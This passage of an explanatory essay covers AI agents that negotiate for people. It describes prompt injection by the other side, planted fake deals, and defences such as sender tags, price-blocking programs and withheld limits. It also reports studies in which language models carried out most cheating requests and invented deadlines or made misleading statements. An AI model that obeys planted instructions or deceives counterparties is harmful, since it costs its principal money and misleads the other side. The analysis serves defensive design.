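Not every model has this weakness. In *PieArena*, GPT-5 bargained over the price of a property with business students who had just finished a negotiation course, and took 60 percent of the gains. But newer models aren't always tougher negotiators. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at getting good deals. A firm should repeat its tests whenever it changes models.

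Liang and Xu found agents making the opposite mistake. Theory predicted agreement after 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. The gains in this experiment shrank with delay, and the extra rounds reduced them by 21 to 34 percent. In practice, the loss is usually far smaller because two AI negotiators can finish a round in seconds, unless each round needs a person's approval.

### Obeying text from the other side

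A negotiator has to read the other side's messages, so prompt injection is hard to avoid. A successful entrant in the MIT competition used prompt injection, and in Liu's tests the worst open model obeyed planted instructions more than half the time.

The other side can also plant a false claim instead of an instruction. Manic (November 2026) reported in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* that nine models together bought an obviously fake bargain in 37 percent of 6,156 shopping trips, although one of them, Claude Opus, never did. These agents weren't haggling, but a delegate that believes a fake discount may also believe a seller who claims to have another buyer at 19,000.

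One defence is to label every message with its sender. Li and Shi tagged messages as coming from the agent's principal or from someone else, mainly because their prompt had made agents suspicious of their own principals. In 12 test cases, wrongful refusals of the principal fell from nine to three, and the tag still worked when the other side tried to forge it. The test was small, however, and a label only helps if the model uses it.

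### Moving the limit out of the model

A more dependable approach is to assume that the other side will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what a fooled model can do. Suppose the buyer values the car at 20,000 dollars and the seller would take 17,000. The buyer uses three safeguards. A separate program blocks any bid or acceptance above 18,000. The only way to make or accept an offer is to fill in a form, as in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, and the buyer tells the seller so at the start. The buyer gives the model a target of 17,000, but not the 18,000 limit or the 20,000 valuation.

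| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The program checks the price | The seller persuades the model to accept 19,500 | The model pays 18,000 when 17,000 would have been enough |
| Only the form makes an offer | The model writes "19,500 works for us" in the chat | The seller now expects to get 19,500 |
| The model doesn't know the 20,000 | A planted instruction asks for the buyer's true maximum | The model mentions that the buyer needs the car this week |

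The price check should add up everything the buyer has to pay. If the seller asks for 17,800 dollars plus a 600-dollar preparation fee, a check that looks only at the price will let through a total of 18,400 dollars.

The form can also cause problems. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 filled in its final contract correctly only 68 percent of the time. Many of the errors were comments added to an otherwise correct answer. If a program can't read the form, the buyer may lose a favorable agreement, so the program should ask the model to try again. The form also doesn't settle whether a court would hold the buyer to a careless promise made in the chat.

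Suppose the seller plants an instruction that takes over the model completely and tells it to bid as high as the program allows. The model tries 19,000 and 18,500, and the program blocks both. It then bids 18,000, and the seller accepts. Splitting the difference between 17,000 and 18,000 would have given a price of 17,500, so the attack costs the buyer 500 dollars, when it could have cost thousands without the program. The buyer can reduce the damage further by having the program stop the talks and send an alert after two blocked bids, since a model that hasn't been taken over and has a target of 17,000 has little reason to make them.

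Bergemann and colleagues' system recorded breaches but didn't block them. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models and think lighter monitoring is enough for the best ones. But a price check is so easy to run that there is little reason to leave it out for any model.

Withholding information from an agent also has drawbacks, as Anthropic found when Project Swap's agents knew too little about their owners. The buyer should therefore withhold only facts that would help the seller, such as the 20,000, and freely share tastes and priorities.

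A neutral program can also compare both sides' secret limits without revealing them. In one version of Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, a verifier told the agents that some price would benefit both, but kept each side's exact value hidden. In the car sale, such a check would save both sides from haggling when no deal is possible. But a seller who could repeat the check with a different minimum each time would soon find the buyer's limit. If the seller knows that the limit is between 17,000 and 20,000 dollars, six checks are enough to place it within 50 dollars. Each side should therefore be allowed to submit only one figure.

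### Working out the limit from the offers

Suppose a delegate knows its limit is 18,000 and bids 16,000, then 17,000, 17,500 and 17,750. Each increase is half the previous one, so the seller can infer that the bids are approaching 18,000. The delegate has revealed its limit without mentioning it, and neither a price check nor a filter on its messages would detect this.

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, measured how much a pattern like this reveals. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which bids rose towards a secret limit of between $2,000 and $8,000, and trained three kinds of program to guess the limit from the bids. The programs came within about $300 of the limit 82 to 83 percent of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would have come that close about 10 percent of the time.

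Rani then added random amounts to the bids, large at first and smaller towards the end. The guessing programs' success fell to between 33 and 40 percent. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97 to 90 percent, and the talks took longer. The buyers paid an average of 90.8 percent of their limit, up from 89.0, which is worse for them even though it counts as an improvement on Rani's measure.

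The bidders followed a fixed formula that ended exactly at the limit, which makes their limits easier to guess than a language model's. But the guessing programs were trained on bids without noise, and a seller who trained one on noisy bids would probably do better.

Random bids can also work badly with a price check. If the program lowers every bid above 18,000 to exactly 18,000, the seller will see that figure repeatedly. It is safer for the program to reject the bid and have the model choose another.

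A buyer who never tells the model the limit avoids much of this problem, because the bids then rise toward the target instead of the limit. A seller who extrapolates from the bids learns only that the buyer hopes to pay 17,000. But a seller who won't go below 17,600 may give up before the model bids above the target.

Reply times can also give the buyer away. If the delegate accepts anything up to 18,000 in seconds but takes an hour to answer a demand for 18,500, the seller can guess that it is asking someone for permission and might get it. The buyer can hide this by having the delegate wait an hour before every reply.

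## May the delegate bluff, and who is bound if it exceeds its authority?

A delegate can hide its principal's limit by refusing to discuss it or by lying about it. Lying sometimes gets a better price but may break the law or the AI developer's rules. If the delegate lies, or agrees to terms it had no permission to accept, the principal is usually responsible.

### Silence, puffery and lies

Suppose a buyer asks the delegate selling the used car what the owner's lowest price is. The owner would take 17,000 dollars and has told the delegate so. The table lists five possible answers and how the professional rules for American lawyers would treat a lawyer who gave each one.

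| Answer | What it is | Under the lawyers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't discuss that" | Silence | Allowed |
| "At 20,000 this car is a steal" | Puffery, or sales talk that nobody takes as fact | Allowed |
| "The owner doesn't want to take less than 19,000" | Misstating the limit | Ordinarily allowed, but disputed |
| "The owner has forbidden me to go below 19,000" | Lying about the delegate's authority | Forbidden |
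| "Another buyer has offered 19,000" | Lying about a fact | Forbidden |

These rules come from the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which states adopt with their own changes. The rule forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official comment, which PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* quotes, leaves room for bluffing because negotiators, by convention, don't ordinarily treat estimates of value or "a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement of a claim" as material facts. Todd, in an ethics column for the District of Columbia's bar association, writes that the rule permits "a degree of guile".

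Lawyers generally don't have to volunteer facts that would help the other side, according to Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*. But Minnesota's stricter version, *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes), drops the word "material" and treats some misleading half-truths as false statements. For example, "The car passed its inspection in March" could count as a false statement if the speaker leaves out that the car failed another in June.

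Ordinary fraud law makes a similar distinction for people who aren't lawyers, such as the car's owner. In 1952 Massachusetts's highest court allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had invented a rival tenant to get a higher rent.

Some lawyers think the allowance for bluffing is narrower than it looks. *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, a post on a law blog, cites two opinions by the Bar Association's ethics committee to argue that a client's true bottom line is a material fact. The committee's example only partly supports this. If a company's board has authorised its lawyer to settle for more than 50 dollars, the lawyer may still say that the client doesn't wish to pay more than 50, but may not say that the board has formally rejected any higher figure.

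Another post on the blog, *Negotiation Ethics and Lying about Your Bottom-Line*, suggests why delegates might need a stricter rule than principals. An owner's limit is an opinion about what the car is worth and can change during the talks, whereas a delegate's limit is an instruction, so a claim about it is either true or false. One reader objected that outsiders can't check such a claim, because the law protects conversations between lawyers and clients. That objection is weaker for an AI negotiator, whose limit is in a written prompt that a court could order the owner to produce.

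Philosophers disagree about whether bluffing is wrong. Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* argues that lying in a negotiation is as wrong as lying anywhere else. A common defence is that people who haggle have all agreed to bluffing. Sherwood replies that if they had, nobody would pay attention to statements about limits, so making them would be pointless. Strudler's *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation* (2023) also rejects this defence, but argues that negotiators can take on the risk of being misled about limits, provided the setting is fair. I find this more convincing for a dealer who haggles every day than for someone who needs a first car to get to work.

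### What AI developers' rules allow

An owner who wants the delegate to bluff also needs a model that will do it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also says that Claude should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it deals with, though it may withhold information. Claude should follow a business's unexplained instructions if there could be a legitimate reason for them, but should be more cautious the more harm they could do.

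The rule for Claude is stricter than the rule for lawyers. Claude should obey an order to keep the owner's minimum price secret, but refuse an order to invent a rival buyer. It should also refuse to say that the owner won't accept less than 19,000 dollars when its prompt gives the minimum as 17,000.

The owner can get much the same effect honestly by setting the delegate's limit at 19,000. The delegate can then truthfully say, "I can't accept less than 19,000." The buyer may wrongly conclude that the owner would refuse 18,000, but the delegate hasn't said so. As with any tightened limit, the owner will lose some sales.

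Developers' rules also cover prompt injection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to handle it by following the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions take priority. Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instruction in the other side's messages as information, not a command. It also wants Claude to be courteous to agents that are courteous, but allows it to be suspicious of clearly adversarial ones.

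Models don't always follow their developers' rules. The agents in Pan and colleagues' bargaining games sometimes made misleading statements or invented deadlines.

### How vague goals encourage cheating

An owner who would never write "lie to the buyer" might still write "get the highest price you can". In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people ask for more cheating when they don't have to spell it out.

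In their first study, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples for it to learn from, or turning a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

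| How people reported | Share who chose full honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules | About 75% |
| Chose examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A second study gave 801 people the choice of reporting for themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

The figure for the dial probably overstates the danger in a negotiation. Anyone who turned the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest, and cheating was the only way to earn more. A car seller can earn more without lying, by opening higher or waiting longer, so asking for the highest price isn't necessarily asking for lies, but it does leave the model to choose between honest and dishonest methods.

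In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a die task in ordinary language. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask machines to cheat any more than they asked other people to. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating in this study and a similar one about tax, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out more of these requests, about 95 percent in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task.

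Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the prompts. In the die task, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A flat ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. The newest of these models came out in 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. Even so, a specific ban takes only a sentence to add, such as "Never mention another buyer unless I have told you about one."

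### What Anthropic asked law firms

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how AI agents should negotiate for people, according to the Swedish article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter said the company wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while still seeking a reasonable outcome. The company was also weighing how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other AI agents without becoming "paranoid". It had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

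*未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary from 凤凰网, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. Anthropic declined to comment, so these details come from unnamed sources.

In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, agents told to consider the other side got only slightly worse deals. Half the agents had orders to be ruthless, and half had orders to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to Opus improved results by six times as much. But employees swapping books with colleagues don't have much to fight over, and ruthlessness might help more in a salary negotiation.

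Lawyers also have to pass an exam and can lose their licence. The Project Swap researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client.

### Actual and apparent authority

A signed statement of the task could help settle an argument between a user and the company that supplies the agent, but it wouldn't affect a car buyer who had never seen it.

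Suppose the owner tells a human delegate never to sell below $17,000, and the delegate signs a sale at $16,500. American law distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what the delegate reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has told the delegate. This delegate had no actual authority to sell at $16,500.

Apparent authority covers what the other side reasonably believes the delegate may do, based on the principal's words or conduct. If the owner writes "My agent is handling the sale" in the advertisement, the buyer has good reason to think the agent can agree on a price. The buyer doesn't know about the limit, so the owner probably has to sell at 16,500, which is 500 less than the dealer would pay.

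A sale at 1,650 would be different, because a sensible buyer would suspect a mistake. A delegate also can't create apparent authority by claiming to be authorized, because the buyer's belief has to come from something the owner did.

The owner can demand the lost 500 dollars from a human delegate who broke the instructions. But an AI negotiator has no money, and the company that supplies it may well have limited its liability in the terms of service.

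An agent can also make a bad deal without exceeding its authority. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* suggests that a Project Deal agent arguably exceeded its mandate when it bought its owner a snowboard he already had. I don't think it did, because he had given it money to spend and hadn't ruled out a second snowboard, and the seller couldn't have known he didn't want one.

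### Envoys who exceed their powers

Treaty law handles secret limits in much the same way. Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an envoy can commit a state by producing full powers, or without them if circumstances show the states concerned didn't require them. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need to produce them.

Under Article 8, what a person signs without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The commission that drafted the convention gave the example of a 1951 agreement on the names of cheeses, which a delegate signed for both Norway and Sweden although apparently only Norway had authorised him. This did no harm because the agreement still needed ratification, which it later received.

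Article 47 covers an envoy who has authority to commit the state but ignores a specific restriction on that authority. The state can't use that restriction to escape the treaty unless it told the other negotiating states about it before the envoy gave consent. Under such a rule, the Irish delegates' secret duty to send the text to Dublin would not have invalidated their consent.

The car's owner can also give notice of a restriction without revealing the 17,000 limit. If the owner told the buyer, "No sale is final until I confirm it," the delegate could not bind the owner to a sale at 16,500.

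### When software makes the contract

An AI negotiator may not count as an agent in law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them. If a court takes that view, the owner can't argue that the AI exceeded its authority. The AI's offer to sell at 16,500 is then the owner's own, and the owner can escape it only on other grounds, such as mistake.

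American law has recognised contracts between programs for decades. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, provides that two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A federal law of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract solely because software took part, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Anthropic therefore went too far when it wrote in its report on Project Deal, as Legal IT Insider notes, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". But neither law explains how to decide whether a language model's action is attributable to a person when the model ignores its instructions.

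Under the 1999 act, a buyer who types 180,000 instead of 18,000 while dealing with the owner's AI can cancel the purchase if the AI gave no chance to correct the error and the buyer reports it promptly. An owner whose AI makes a similar error has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may enact. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another method. But if the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect an action, and the user could not reasonably have expected it, the other side can't rely on it. An owner would probably be bound by a sale at 16,500 but not by one at 1,650. A buyer who got the lower price by planting instructions in a message would have an especially weak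 claim.

Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a trading platform led programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the platform cancelled the trades. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer who set the extreme price had known. It found that he had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake, and ruled that the platform had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. That test is hard to apply to a language model, because no programmer chooses its prices.

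Principals are also unlikely to escape responsibility for what their AI says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a bereavement discount, although the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed or used AI from arguing in court that it caused the harm autonomously. So a seller whose delegate invents a rival buyer is unlikely to be excused because nobody told it to lie.

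### Signed digital mandates

Principals can avoid some of these disputes by giving the other side proof of what the delegate may do. The signed mandates in AP2, Google's payments protocol, can serve as that proof. The version Google announced in September 2025 has three kinds of signed record.

| Record | Who signs it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The user | What the agent may buy, with conditions such as which shops it may use and when its permission ends |
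| Cart mandate | The seller, then the user | The exact goods and price |
| Payment mandate | The user | Payment details, and a notice to the bank and card network that an AI agent took part |

Each signature is a code that only the holder of a secret digital key can produce but anyone can check. A seller can therefore confirm that an intent mandate came from the user's key and that nobody has altered it.

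The seller can't check whether the user understood the mandate, or whether a thief was using the key. People can also agree on what the user signed but disagree about what it allowed. For example, they might dispute whether a mandate for "a reliable family car under 20,000 dollars" let the agent buy a two-door coupe. AP2 preserves the evidence, but the law and the card networks' rules determine who bears the loss.

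AP2 suits ordinary shopping better than haggling, because a seller who reads "up to 20,000 dollars" will ask for 20,000. The buyer can avoid this by signing only the finished deal, such as 18,200 dollars for the car, and telling the seller at the start that nothing is binding until then.

A buyer who wants the delegate to close the deal alone can show the seller a mandate for 18,000 and keep the 20,000 private. If the delegate then carelessly agrees to 19,500 in the chat, the seller can hardly claim to have believed the delegate had that authority.
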